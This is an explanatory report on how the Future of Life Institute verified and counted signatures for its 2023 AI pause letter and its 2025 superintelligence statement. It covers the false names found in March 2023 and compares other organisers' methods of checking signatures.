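# Signature counts and verification in the 2023 AI pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

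## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation in Campbell, California, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. It has written open letters and collected signatures for them since 2015, and two of these letters drew tens of thousands of signatures each. "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the pause letter), published in March 2023, called on AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. The "Statement on Superintelligence" (the superintelligence statement), published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms all humans. FLI displays a single signature count beside each text, and journalists and campaigners cite it as a sign of how many people agree. How reliable that sign is depends on how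 FLI adds names submitted through a web form to the count. That process failed publicly in March 2023, when the pause letter's list briefly included people who had not signed, such as Xi Jinping.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he founded in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Musk was the best-known signer of the pause letter. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting it. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signers learned of the letter only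 when FLI asked them to sign it.

### The pause letter

In its central request, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs" to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised computers. The letter asks for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. As a fallback, it calls for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly. It names no country and mentions OpenAI only to quote the company's remarks about slowing down.

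The letter proposes that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols should make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. Developers would also work with policymakers on measures including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

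FLI did not define a model's "power" in its main request. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day the news broke that the letter gives no way to measure it, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, made the same complaint to Reuters. FLI replied in its FAQs that most researchers accept the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That answer is reasonable, but FLI published it on 31 March, after the first signers had signed.

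The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and FLI still treats that as its release date. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on 22 March 2024 that FLI had published it exactly a year before. Most readers first saw it about a week after that date. FLI had shared the text early under embargo, and someone posted it on social media too soon. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the full text to the Effective Altruism Forum at 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of 28 March in California if the forum's clock runs on universal time. Reuters and Fortune both covered the letter on 29 March. The rate of signing is therefore better measured from 28 or 29 March, since counting from the 22nd would add a week in which the public could hardly have signed.

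No major AI company heeded the 2023 letter's call for a pause, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, an Associated Press report on FLI's next big campaign.

### The superintelligence statement

The pause letter had seven paragraphs, while the 2025 statement is a single thirty-word sentence. The signers call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, to be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". They set no fixed duration and do not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met.

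The sign-up site for the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* has a short paragraph of context above the statement. The paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a slightly looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

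In the context paragraph, FLI also explains why it collects names. It wants the list to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and prominent people are against racing towards superintelligence. In philosophy and game theory, common knowledge is something that everybody knows, knows that the others know, and so on. A scientist who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet because she believes she is alone, and she would learn otherwise from a long public list. On this reasoning, the list is useful even if no government acts on the statement.

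FLI addressed the pause letter to AI labs and, if they did not act, to governments, but the 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone. O'Brien thought it was aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign. He said he hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

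FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 04:01 universal time that day, and FLI's subsequent monthly bulletin, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, has the same date. However, FLI's index of open letters lists the statement under 22 September 2025, and its website now carries the launch release under 27 March 2026. The September date may be a slip, or it may mark some private stage of the campaign, since supporters were circulating the text well before October. In either case, the public could sign only from 22 October.

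### From a web form to a published number

Signature lists like these have the same basic parts: a form, stored entries, some kind of check, a public list, and a displayed signature count.

Suppose Maria, a nurse in Porto, wants to sign the superintelligence statement. She enters her name, occupation and email address in the form. Her entry is now a *submission*, even if the organiser never publishes or counts it. The organiser stores submissions where outsiders cannot see them.

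The organiser then checks the submission, and the most common method is *email verification*. The organiser sends a link to the address that Maria typed and counts her submission only after somebody opens it. The Leiden Declaration, another public text that people can sign online, sends signers a single-use link that expires after twenty minutes, and they fill in their display name only after clicking it. Opening the link shows that Maria controls the email address, but not that she is Maria. If she had typed a film star's name with her own address, the link would still have worked, and the result would be a *false signature*, a submission in the name of someone who did not sign or does not exist.

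Organisers need more than the ordinary checks to catch false signatures. On its signatory pages, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls a signature *verified* only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared that they signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, which announced that the Quebec research institute's founder had signed the pause letter, could meet the second condition. FLI is unlikely to telephone Maria, a nurse in Porto, and she has probably made no public announcement, so her name may well pass the ordinary checks and appear on the list without being verified.

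Organisers can check signatures before publishing them, or publish them first and remove false ones later. In the thread *FLI open letter* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a commenter who had helped to run an earlier petition said that he and a colleague read every name before it went up. They checked every hour or two, so new names appeared in batches through the day. He and others in the thread thought FLI was instead adding names to the pause letter automatically and deleting bad ones when they were discovered. The automatic method is faster, but it leaves a false name in public view until somebody notices.

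The last part is the *headline total*, the number that an organiser displays beside a text. It need not be a count of the names listed below it, because an organiser can add signatures that someone else has gathered. FLI's total for the superintelligence statement includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed on the first day that Ekō's route involved less checking and more privacy. Two of FLI's pages show different totals for the statement. An organiser can also withhold the total, as FLI does on its index of letters, which shows "Hidden" in place of a number for its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

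### Invited signers and the public

Maria came to the form by herself, but most of the people named in news reports did not. A *notable signatory* is a well-known signer whom the organiser lists by name near the top. Organisers approach most of these people before launch so that the text is published with famous names already on it.

For the pause letter FLI did this under the embargo. By the morning of 29 March Kahn could list Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The 2025 campaign took longer to prepare. In the LessWrong post *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a supporter mentioned having circulated the statement "in secret for months" and acknowledged that some readers might regret missing the chance to sign before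 the release. Hardin then announced a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, five Nobel laureates and "hundreds of others". Several notable people signed both texts, including Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Mostaque and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

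Members of the public sign after launch. On the pause letter's page, FLI invites readers to "demonstrate your support" by adding a signature. For the 2025 statement, it also has a sharing page, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, with ready-made social media posts and a template to which organisations can add their logos. People who sign on the main site may add a comment of up to 600 characters, which appears next to their name.

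Invited signers attract the publicity, but in 2025 members of the public clearly supplied most of the signatures. On release day, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) referred to "hundreds of public figures", while FLI announced more than 15,000 signatures on social media. The split is harder to see for the pause letter because the early leak mixed invited signers with anyone who found the form.

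Notable signatories are often verified, but not always. Organisers have had direct contact with a professor who agreed to sign after they wrote to her, and FLI stated in its FAQs that all the signatories at the top of the pause letter's list were genuine. But people also have more reason to fake a famous name, and one submitted through the public form comes without that direct contact.

### Who quotes the numbers

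Journalists reported the 2023 letter's signature count from the first day. Fortune put "over 1,100" in its headline, and Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) reported in its second sentence on the letter that more than 1,000 people had signed. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800. In 2025 reporters focused more on who had signed. O'Brien named fifteen signers on release day and gave no total.

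Campaigners use the signature counts to support their case. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, cited its "more than 30,000" signers and immediately added that it had represented a widespread and fast-growing concern. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised its own statement on extinction risk in 2023, introduced the superintelligence statement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* by citing its 50,000 signatories, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signature total doesn't show whether the group was the broadest, because breadth concerns the variety of signatories.

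Supporters were open about these uses. In the LessWrong thread on the pause letter, one commenter argued that scientists, lobbyists, politicians and journalists could point to it to justify their own work on AI risk, even if no lab ever paused. Another expected the benefit to come from a headline about industry leaders agreeing. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* looked forward to 100,000 signatures and beyond, and said the number of researchers among the signers would matter at such milestones. It also said that when an employee of an AI lab signs, coworkers who have already signed face fewer personal consequences.

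FLI rounded up its signature count in the heading of its newsletter after the launch, writing "Over 65,000" there but "almost 65,000" in the text below.

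## How false names got onto the pause letter

FLI let false names onto the pause letter's public list by displaying submissions before checking them. The sign-up form was already live while the letter was under embargo, meaning journalists and invited signers could see it early if they agreed to keep it private until a set time. Once somebody shared the link, strangers could enter any name and it would appear on the page.

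### The night of 28 March

FLI has not said who shared the letter early or when, but other records narrow down the time. Perrigo (2023) published *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* in Time at 04:01 universal time on 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York. News outlets often publish at that minute because an embargo has just ended, and Bloomberg Law's report on the 2025 statement appeared at the same time of day. Stein-Perlman's forum post came three minutes after Perrigo's report. The embargo on the pause letter therefore probably ended at midnight in New York.

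At least one false name, that of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was on the list more than an hour before that. LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed, and a commenter linked to his tweet in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a fuller copy of the LessWrong thread about the letter. A tweet's ID number includes the time of posting, and the number in that link gives 02:55 universal time, or 22:55 on 28 March in New York.

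FLI apparently kept editing the letter after it began circulating it. Wired's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes a reference to a "currently-being-trained GPT-5" that does not appear in the published text.

One LessWrong commenter complained that FLI did not even have a "verification hold", a delay for staff to check names before publishing them. The commenter was judging from outside, but the published entries support the complaint. On 29 March, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported a signer listed as "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist". John Wick is an assassin in a series of action films, and the Continental is the hotel where he stays. Anyone who read that entry beforehand would have rejected it, so the names must have been published automatically or with little review.

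People outside FLI had to find the false names. LeCun found his own name on the list, a journalist asked FLI about two others, and forum users searched for more.

### The six documented names

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-documented case. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, for the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires, that Altman's name stood at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman therefore seemed to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell emailed FLI, and Anthony Aguirre replied the same night that the signature was fake and that FLI had removed it. After the embargo ended and the letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name appeared again. If Gorrell was looking at the live page and not an old copy, FLI had not blocked a name it had just found to be false. Gorrell does not record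 how long the second entry stayed up.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was also near the top of the list before the embargo ended, and Aguirre's reply covered him too. Hendrix likewise reported on 29 March that FLI had removed both men's names. Nobody reported seeing Gates on the list again.

The best evidence that LeCun did not sign is his own denial. A commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that his name had been on the list only briefly and that FLI had already deleted it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* later named him among the people false signers had impersonated.

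The evidence for the Xi Jinping entry is a copy that a forum user pasted in the same thread. It gave Xi's affiliation as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and his position as chairman of the Communist Party, followed by several foreign honours, including the Order of the Golden Eagle and the Order of Saint Andrew. Another user replied that the typo cast doubt on whether Xi had signed. The copy is believable because few people would invent such details for a forum comment, but no reporter claimed to have seen the entry. Vice named Xi among the people impersonated without saying how it knew, and added that FLI had since cleaned up the list.

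Other outlets then repeated the claim less accurately. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited The Guardian, placed Xi and LeCun among the letter's roughly 1,800 signatures and dated its release to 22 March. A reader could easily conclude that both names had been on the list for over a week. But LeCun's was gone within a day or so of his denial, and FLI had probably deleted both well before the count reached 1,800.

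On the day of his report, Gorrell wrote that the rapper Ja Rule "seems to have appeared" at the top of the list. That was almost certainly 29 March, because he and Fortune both counted just over 1,100 signers. Gorrell took the entry for a prank based on a routine in which the comedian Dave Chappelle mocked the idea of asking Ja Rule for his views on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither Gorrell nor Hendrix, who saw the John Wick entry, recorded when FLI removed the name he had found.

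Gorrell reports that Altman, Gates and Ja Rule appeared at the top of the list, where FLI puts its notable signatories, although names submitted through the public form should have appeared further down. The page may have shown the newest names first for a while, or an FLI staff member may have believed the famous names were genuine and moved them up. The second explanation would reflect worse on FLI, which has not said what happened.

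### FLI's explanation

Aguirre told Gorrell that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had removed the two fakes and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it learned of them, but he did not explain how they had got in. FLI explained this on 31 March, in an FAQ answer about signers who had hedged and others who said they had never signed. It blamed the early leak, wrote that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish widely, and said it had since improved its process.

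FLI's explanation fits some of the seven known entries, which cover six names because Altman's appeared twice. The entries for LeCun and Gates and the first for Altman date from before midnight in New York, as FLI's account requires. Altman's second entry and Ja Rule's came after the embargo. John Wick was still on the list on 29 March, after reporters had covered the letter, so even if someone added him during the leak, FLI had missed him. Xi's entry could belong to either period, because the forum user quoted it in a thread that seems to have opened just after midnight, but somebody could have added it hours earlier.

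The leak also cannot explain why submissions appeared without a check. If nobody had shared the link early, FLI would have opened the same form to the public at midnight, when the first news reports came out, and the pranksters would have arrived then. The leak probably did make things harder, since FLI's staff were still dealing with the first false names when the launch brought a crowd. But FLI chose to publish names first and remove false ones later. The FAQs therefore give too much weight to the person who broke the embargo and too little to the form.

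FLI's word "maliciously" is also stronger than the evidence. On 29 March, The Verge advised readers to treat new names with caution and mentioned that someone had reportedly added Altman's as a joke (the report is reproduced in TechYes' *Elon musk ai researchers pause research open letter*). The medals in Xi's entry and the job title in John Wick's also read like jokes. LeCun's name could have been added as a joke, to embarrass him or to make the letter look stronger, and nobody has come forward to say which.

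FLI vouched only for the names near the top of the list, both in the FAQs and in a notice on the letter's page. In the notice, which Gorrell copied out, FLI said it had stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. Vice reported that FLI had confirmed "all signatories" through direct communication, but this is very unlikely to have been true of everyone on a list that had passed 1,000 names in about a day. FLI probably meant the well-known signers and employees of large AI companies whom Vice had listed in the text just before.

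### Impersonations, jokes and doubted signatures

Signing as a real person attributes to them an opinion they may not hold. This does the most harm when the signature is believable and would matter if it were real. The false Altman signature met both conditions, since a call for a pause from the head of OpenAI would have been major news. Altman in fact disagreed with the letter, and criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Two months after the letter, he did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

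LeCun had to publicly deny signing the letter. FLI quickly deleted his name, but as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, he had already heard it was on the list, so the deletion did little for FLI's reputation with him. Nobody believed Xi's signature, which was misspelled and showed only that FLI was not checking names. A credible signature from him would have mattered a great deal, since people in the same thread were arguing about whether China would ignore a pause.

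A joke name does less harm to any individual. John Wick is a fictional character with no views to misrepresent, and few people would have taken Ja Rule's entry as his considered opinion on AI training runs. Each joke name still inflates the signature count, but the greater harm is to the other signers, because a reader who notices one has reason to doubt the other signatures.

Some real signatures came under suspicion too. Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque had both signed, but a sceptical reader could not tell that from a list that also included Altman's name. According to Gorrell, Reuters reporter Krystal Hu confirmed that they had. Max Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari. His word was weaker support than Hu's because he ran the organisation whose list was in doubt, but Bengio soon confirmed his own signature by speaking at a press conference as a signer on 29 March. A lecturer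 whose signature colleagues suspected was a prank would have had no reporter to check it and no press conference to appear at.

Because the list was known to contain fake names, someone who regretted signing could also have falsely claimed to have been impersonated, and outsiders would have had trouble disproving it. There is no evidence that anyone did this. The signers who publicly qualified their support did not deny that they had signed.

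### How many false names there were

Six false names are documented, but the true number is almost certainly higher. Hendrix wrote that FLI had removed Altman, Gates "and others", and Vice gave its three names as examples. FLI did not publish a count of the entries it removed.

The six false names are a minimum, equal to about a third of one per cent of the 1,800 or so signatures that Reuters reported on 31 March. People found them only because they were famous or absurd, so they give no basis for estimating how many others were false. If someone had typed in Maria, the nurse from Porto, without her knowledge, no reader would have had a reason to doubt her signature, and she might never have found out.

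After FLI deleted a false entry, the only evidence left to outsiders was whatever someone had happened to copy, as the forum user did with Xi's. One commenter in the LessWrong thread posted a screenshot, but it shows FLI's notice about the pause in displaying names and no false entry.

A handful of fake signatures made almost no difference to the total. Even if one in ten had been fake, more than 1,600 of the 1,800 would have been real. The position of the false names and whose they were mattered more, because reporters wrote about the top of the list, where a single false signature from Sam Altman could change the coverage.

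### The damage to trust

Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they were "shocked" by some of the names, that the list was "basically impossible to vet", and that they "didn't trust any of it". He does not name them or say how many there were, so it is unclear how common this reaction was. Still, their remarks show how quickly doubt spread from a few names to the whole list, including the signers whom reporters had confirmed.

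Some of the criticism came from LessWrong, where FLI could reasonably have hoped for support because many readers already worried about advanced AI. One critic there called the signature drive "a bit of a self-defeating exercise". Another listed the unverifiable names among several objections and called them "a pretty big mistake". A third expected the letter to antagonise researchers who were building more capable systems, and thought that accepting names without personal verification would make the reaction worse. One commenter, who had helped run an earlier petition, estimated that checking the email addresses of high-profile signers would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours, and offered to help FLI do it.

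Reporters also became more careful. Hendrix ended his article by observing that the letter, which asks whether machines should be allowed to flood our information channels with untruth, had "an authenticity problem of its own". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) attributed the confirmation of the signers to FLI in its report of 29 March. That was sensible, but it left readers relying on an organisation that had just published a false signature in Sam Altman's name.

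The false names did not stop people from signing, and the published count kept rising over the next two days. The harm they did to the letter's reputation among people who had not signed is harder to judge, because other complaints arrived at the same time. Vice blamed the uproar on the false names, on signers who had backed away from parts of the letter, and on the many researchers who disagreed with its proposal. Those researchers, such as the linguist Emily Bender, objected to the letter's argument and would have done so even if every signature had been genuine.

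FLI also had defenders on LessWrong. One conceded that the poor validation was "a miss" but thought the harm would stay limited as long as FLI had validated the top 40 names. Someone replied that FLI had "definitely" not done so when the thread began, and asked whether anyone from FLI had said on the record that the remaining signers were legitimate. Another user wrote that FLI should have verified signatures from the beginning but had since corrected course, and posted the screenshot of its notice as proof.

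## How signatures are checked before they are published

FLI's web form for the pause letter had accepted and displayed signatures in a single step. In March 2023, FLI kept accepting submissions but stopped displaying new names so that staff could check them first.

### The halt of March 2023

The notice Gorrell copied was headed "Signatories list paused due to high demand", and the same words appear in a reader's repost of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page to an online discussion group. FLI attributed the pause to the number of people signing and did not mention false names, although it had deleted two the night before. Both reasons probably applied, because a small staff that can check a hundred invited signers individually cannot check a thousand strangers in a day.

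The halt kept new false names off the page but did not remove any already there. FLI left the existing list up and vouched for the names near the top, but did not mark where the top ended, so readers could not tell how far down the list this assurance extended. None of the six documented false names is among the first 200 entries on the reposted page. Most of those entries belong to professors and heads of organisations, which suggests that FLI had sorted the list by then, since a list in order of signing would have been more mixed. But Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, appears twice, in 13th and 66th place.

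The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was probably holding back a large number of signatures within two days. In its FAQs, dated 31 March, FLI claimed that the signers included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, while Reuters reported that day that the whole list had a little over 1,800 names. FLI kept updating the FAQs, so its figures may be later than that date. If they do date from 31 March, FLI had not yet published about half of the signatures it had collected.

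It is unclear when FLI began displaying new names again, or what it had changed by then. Aguirre mentioned tighter vetting to Gorrell, and the FAQs mentioned an improved process, but neither gave details. FLI did not fully describe its checks until much later.

### FLI's rule, check by check

The Future of Life Institute now states on its signatory lists that all published signatures are subject to email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its "data vetting team". Its two grounds for calling a signature verified, direct contact and public declarations, are additional to these checks.

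The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the same wording about signature checks for very different letters. *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) had it on its signatory list by 31 October 2025, and in 2026 FLI was also using it for an older letter on research priorities. The wording is better read as a general policy than as a record of what FLI did for any one letter. FLI collected most of the signatures on those two letters about a decade ago, and it collected the pause letter's first thousand before it tightened its checks. It does not say whether it later applied the new checks to these earlier signatures.

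Email verification removes submissions with invented or mistyped addresses. It also removes most submissions that give another person's real address, because the owner ignores the unexpected message. It does not stop a prankster who signs under a false name with his own address. Change.org, a petition website, relies on email confirmation for people who sign without logging in. Its *Petition guide* tells users that they may open an account under a pseudonym, initials or the name of a group, and that Change.org "does not verify identities". FLI has not said whether it was confirming addresses in March 2023, but doing so would have done little to stop the well-known fake signatures, because whoever entered them needed only an inbox.

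The check takes the organiser almost no time because the signer does the work. Some signers never complete it because they overlook the message or it goes to a spam folder, and the organiser cannot tell these people from pranksters.

Filters for spam and duplicates take even less time. FLI does not explain how its filters match entries, but the two entries for Craig Peters show how a simple filter can fail. The higher entry reads "CEO, Getty Images" and the lower one "Getty Images, CEO", so a program that compares whole lines would not recognise them as duplicates. The different word order may mean that FLI's staff typed in an entry for Peters by hand after inviting him, and that he or his office then filled in the form. An organiser could catch such pairs by matching names alone, but would then delete one of the entries when two real people share a name. Maria, our nurse in Porto, may well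 share hers with another signer.

Staff review is the only one of the three basic checks that would have stopped the names that embarrassed FLI. A reviewer would have caught the John Wick and Xi Jinping entries on a first reading. Ordinary names are harder to check. The reposted page includes an assistant professor at the University of Caen listed only as "Jorel". This is probably a real academic who filled in only one name, but a reviewer might hesitate because Superman's father is called Jor-El. The reviewer could settle the matter in a few minutes with the university's staff directory. Most members of the public aren't listed in a comparable directory, so for a name like Maria's the reviewer can judge only whether the entry looks plausible, which can't distinguish a true entry from a false one that uses an ordinary name.

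Review time also grows in proportion to the number of signers. At thirty seconds a name, reviewing the 15,000 signatures that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced on the superintelligence statement's release day would take 125 hours. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff, so each of them would have to spend about three and a half hours on the task on the busiest day of the campaign. At five seconds a name, the total falls to 21 hours, which a small team could manage, but that is only enough time to spot obviously absurd entries. FLI may also announce a total before its staff have read all the names, since its rule covers published signatures and does not specify how it treats those it counts but does not display.

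Direct contact is a much stronger check if FLI finds the contact details itself. If staff write to Yoshua Bengio at his institute, an impersonator would need control of Bengio's own account to send a false confirmation. If they write to the address on the form, they only repeat the email check. FLI does not say which it means by "direct contact". Finding contact details independently is slow, and an organiser can accept a delay of a day or two for dozens of people but not for tens of thousands.

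When a signer has publicly declared their support, FLI only has to find the declaration to confirm the signature. In Joe's Journal's *Why would you want to build an AI that’s smarter than humans?*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt says he was honoured to be among the early signers of the 2025 statement, and links to it. Anyone can confirm his signature by reading the post, whereas readers have to take FLI's word for signatures it checked by direct contact. However, few signers make such declarations, and those who do are mostly people with an audience, whom FLI can most easily reach in other ways.

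As a last safeguard after publication, the Future of Life Institute gives an email address on the pause letter's page for anyone who believes that their signature "has been added in error". This helps only people who learn that they are listed.

### Other designs

The earlier petition described in the LessWrong thread, in support of the blogger Scott Alexander, had no separate class of verified names. If the two organisers were unsure about an entry, they left it out until they had asked someone else or thought it over. One organiser said this kept a number of fake names off the list but caused a short delay for everyone. The method amounts to FLI's staff review with more care over doubtful cases. Two volunteers can manage that for a modest petition, but the thirty-second arithmetic applies to them as well.

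The Center for AI Safety released its own one-sentence statement on extinction risk two months after the pause letter. The letter's troubles were still recent, and the Center was much more cautious. Before launch it built a system that required signers to confirm a work email address. This is a stronger test than confirming any address, because universities and companies issue addresses to their employees, and a prankster cannot easily get an OpenAI address in Sam Altman's name. Some submissions still came from addresses that the organisers could not confidently connect with the person named, and they set these aside for further checks.

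As a result, the list hardly changed during the days when most people were looking at it. One supporter complained on a forum that no new signatures had appeared since at least a day before the announcement. He was thinking of well-known people who signed at a friend's request and then could not find their names on the list. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation running the statement seemed untrustworthy. He offered to find volunteers to help.

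A person helping the organisers replied with three reasons for the delay. First, the organisers had to decide who was prominent enough to list, because they thought the statement would have more authority if every name met a certain standard. Second, some signers had not opened their confirmation emails, so the organisers made the emails more eye-catching and added a line to the form telling people to expect one. Third, they still had to deal with the doubtful addresses. The helper expected to publish all the noteworthy names within days. The supporter answered that attention would drop fast and that more people should have been on hand for the first surge.

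The Center for AI Safety can leave a genuine signature off its list because the signatory isn't prominent enough. Someone could open every link the organisers sent and still not appear, so a name's absence doesn't show that it failed a check.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page says the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts take severe AI risks seriously, the same purpose that FLI later gave for its 2025 list. Delays in publishing signatures work against this purpose, because a signature that nobody can see adds nothing to common knowledge. One supporter argued that an academic would get little practical use from seeing Geoffrey Hinton's name, but a good deal from learning which colleagues at her own university had signed. The organisers still kept the check. A signer who opened the confirmation link too late reached a page where the Center for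 AI Safety apologised, asked them to try again and called the step important for "signatory integrity".

The Leiden Declaration, a text about AI in mathematical research, instead labels most names with the evidence for the signature. The label is either "ORCID", a free identifier that researchers use to connect themselves with their publications, or "verified email". The declaration's *Signatories* page gives a total of 4,443 and shows 100 names, of which 78 have the ORCID label, 13 have the email label and 9 have none. All 13 people with the email label give a university as their affiliation, so the organisers may reserve it for institutional addresses. The unlabelled names include a high-school student, a high-school teacher, a Romanian association and several academics.

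ORCID does not prove identity either, because anyone can register for an identifier. But an identifier usually leads to a record, and a mathematician's record that lists fifteen papers and two employers is hard to fake as a joke. A new, empty record proves little more than an email address does. The design's main advantage is that the organisers need not apply one standard to everybody. They can admit the student from Évian-les-Bains without letting readers mistake his entry for a confirmed professor's. The design suits the Leiden Declaration because most of its signers are researchers who already have an identifier. FLI could not do the same for members of the general public, such as nurses and retired teachers.

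Governments can compare signers with official records, which none of these organisers can do. When people back a European citizens' initiative, a formal request for the European Commission to propose a law, the authorities of the EU member states validate their statements of support and certify the number. The system handles signers' personal data for both organisers and national authorities, and the Commission publishes a privacy statement for it. Certification would settle most doubts about a headline total, but FLI cannot use it because its signers come from all over the world and no authority has a duty to check them. Many people would also refuse to give a campaign group their identity details.

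### The two errors

With any of these designs, the organiser may publish a signature that the named person never gave, or may omit or delay a genuine one. FLI made the first error in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety made the second in the following months. A stricter check usually lets through fewer false signatures but omits or delays more genuine ones.

Suppose an organiser receives 10,000 submissions, of which 9,800 are genuine and 200 are false. As a light check, the organiser sends a link to the address each person gave. Five per cent of the genuine signers never open it, which leaves 9,310. Of the false submissions, 80 give an address the prankster does not control, so 120 get through. The published list has 9,430 names, and about 1.3 per cent of them are false.

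Now suppose the organiser requires a work email address. Only 6,000 genuine signers complete the check, because many others are retired, self-employed, students, or unwilling to use an employer's address for politics. Ten false names also get through, leaving a shorter list of 6,010 with about one false name in 600.

The stricter check has kept out 110 more false names but also 3,310 more genuine ones, or about 30 real supporters for each fake. It is worth having only if publishing one fake does more harm than losing 30 real signers. That is plausible for a false signature in Sam Altman's name but hard to believe for one in the name of an unknown nurse, although the nurse might consider the harm greater.

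Because the harm from a false signature depends so much on whose name it is, it makes sense to check famous names more strictly than others. Suppose that 100 of the 9,430 names that passed the light check are famous, and that five of those are false. Staff hold all 100 back for up to two days and contact each person through details they have found independently. This removes the five false names and slightly delays the 95 real ones, while the other 9,215 genuine signers appear at once. FLI describes roughly this system. But 115 false names remain, so the share of false names falls only from 1.3 to 1.2 per cent. Stricter checks on famous names therefore make news reports more reliable but barely change the reliability of the headline total.

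The total in the example is also too low. The organiser publishes 9,425 names although 9,800 people really tried to sign, because unopened emails removed far more genuine signatures than pranksters added false ones. The numbers are invented and real campaigns may differ, but a list with some false names can still understate a campaign's support.

### The 2025 statement

With the 2025 statement, FLI seems to have avoided the conditions that caused the trouble in 2023. In Joe's Journal, Gordon-Levitt describes a "first round of signatories", after which FLI opened the statement to anybody. Because the invited names were settled before the public could sign, it was harder than in 2023 for a stranger to get into the top of the list.

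Less is known about the checks on everyone else. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows the signature count and an address for corrections on the statement's site, but does not describe there how it vets names. FLI's general rule was in place on another letter's list nine days after the statement launched, so FLI probably applied the same checks to the statement. If so, each published name has passed an email check, and a staff member has at least glanced at it.

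There seem to be no reports of false names on the 2025 list. That is fairly good evidence that the famous names are real, because reporters around the world wrote about Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the Nobel laureates, and any of them who had not signed would have had good reason to object. It is weak evidence about the other names, because staff review removes famous and ridiculous fakes before publication, and those were the only kind that outsiders caught in 2023. If one per cent of the roughly 66,000 signatures collected on FLI's own site were false, there would be more than 600 false signatures, most of them probably under names no reader would question. FLI might also have quietly deleted some false names, as it did at first in 2023.

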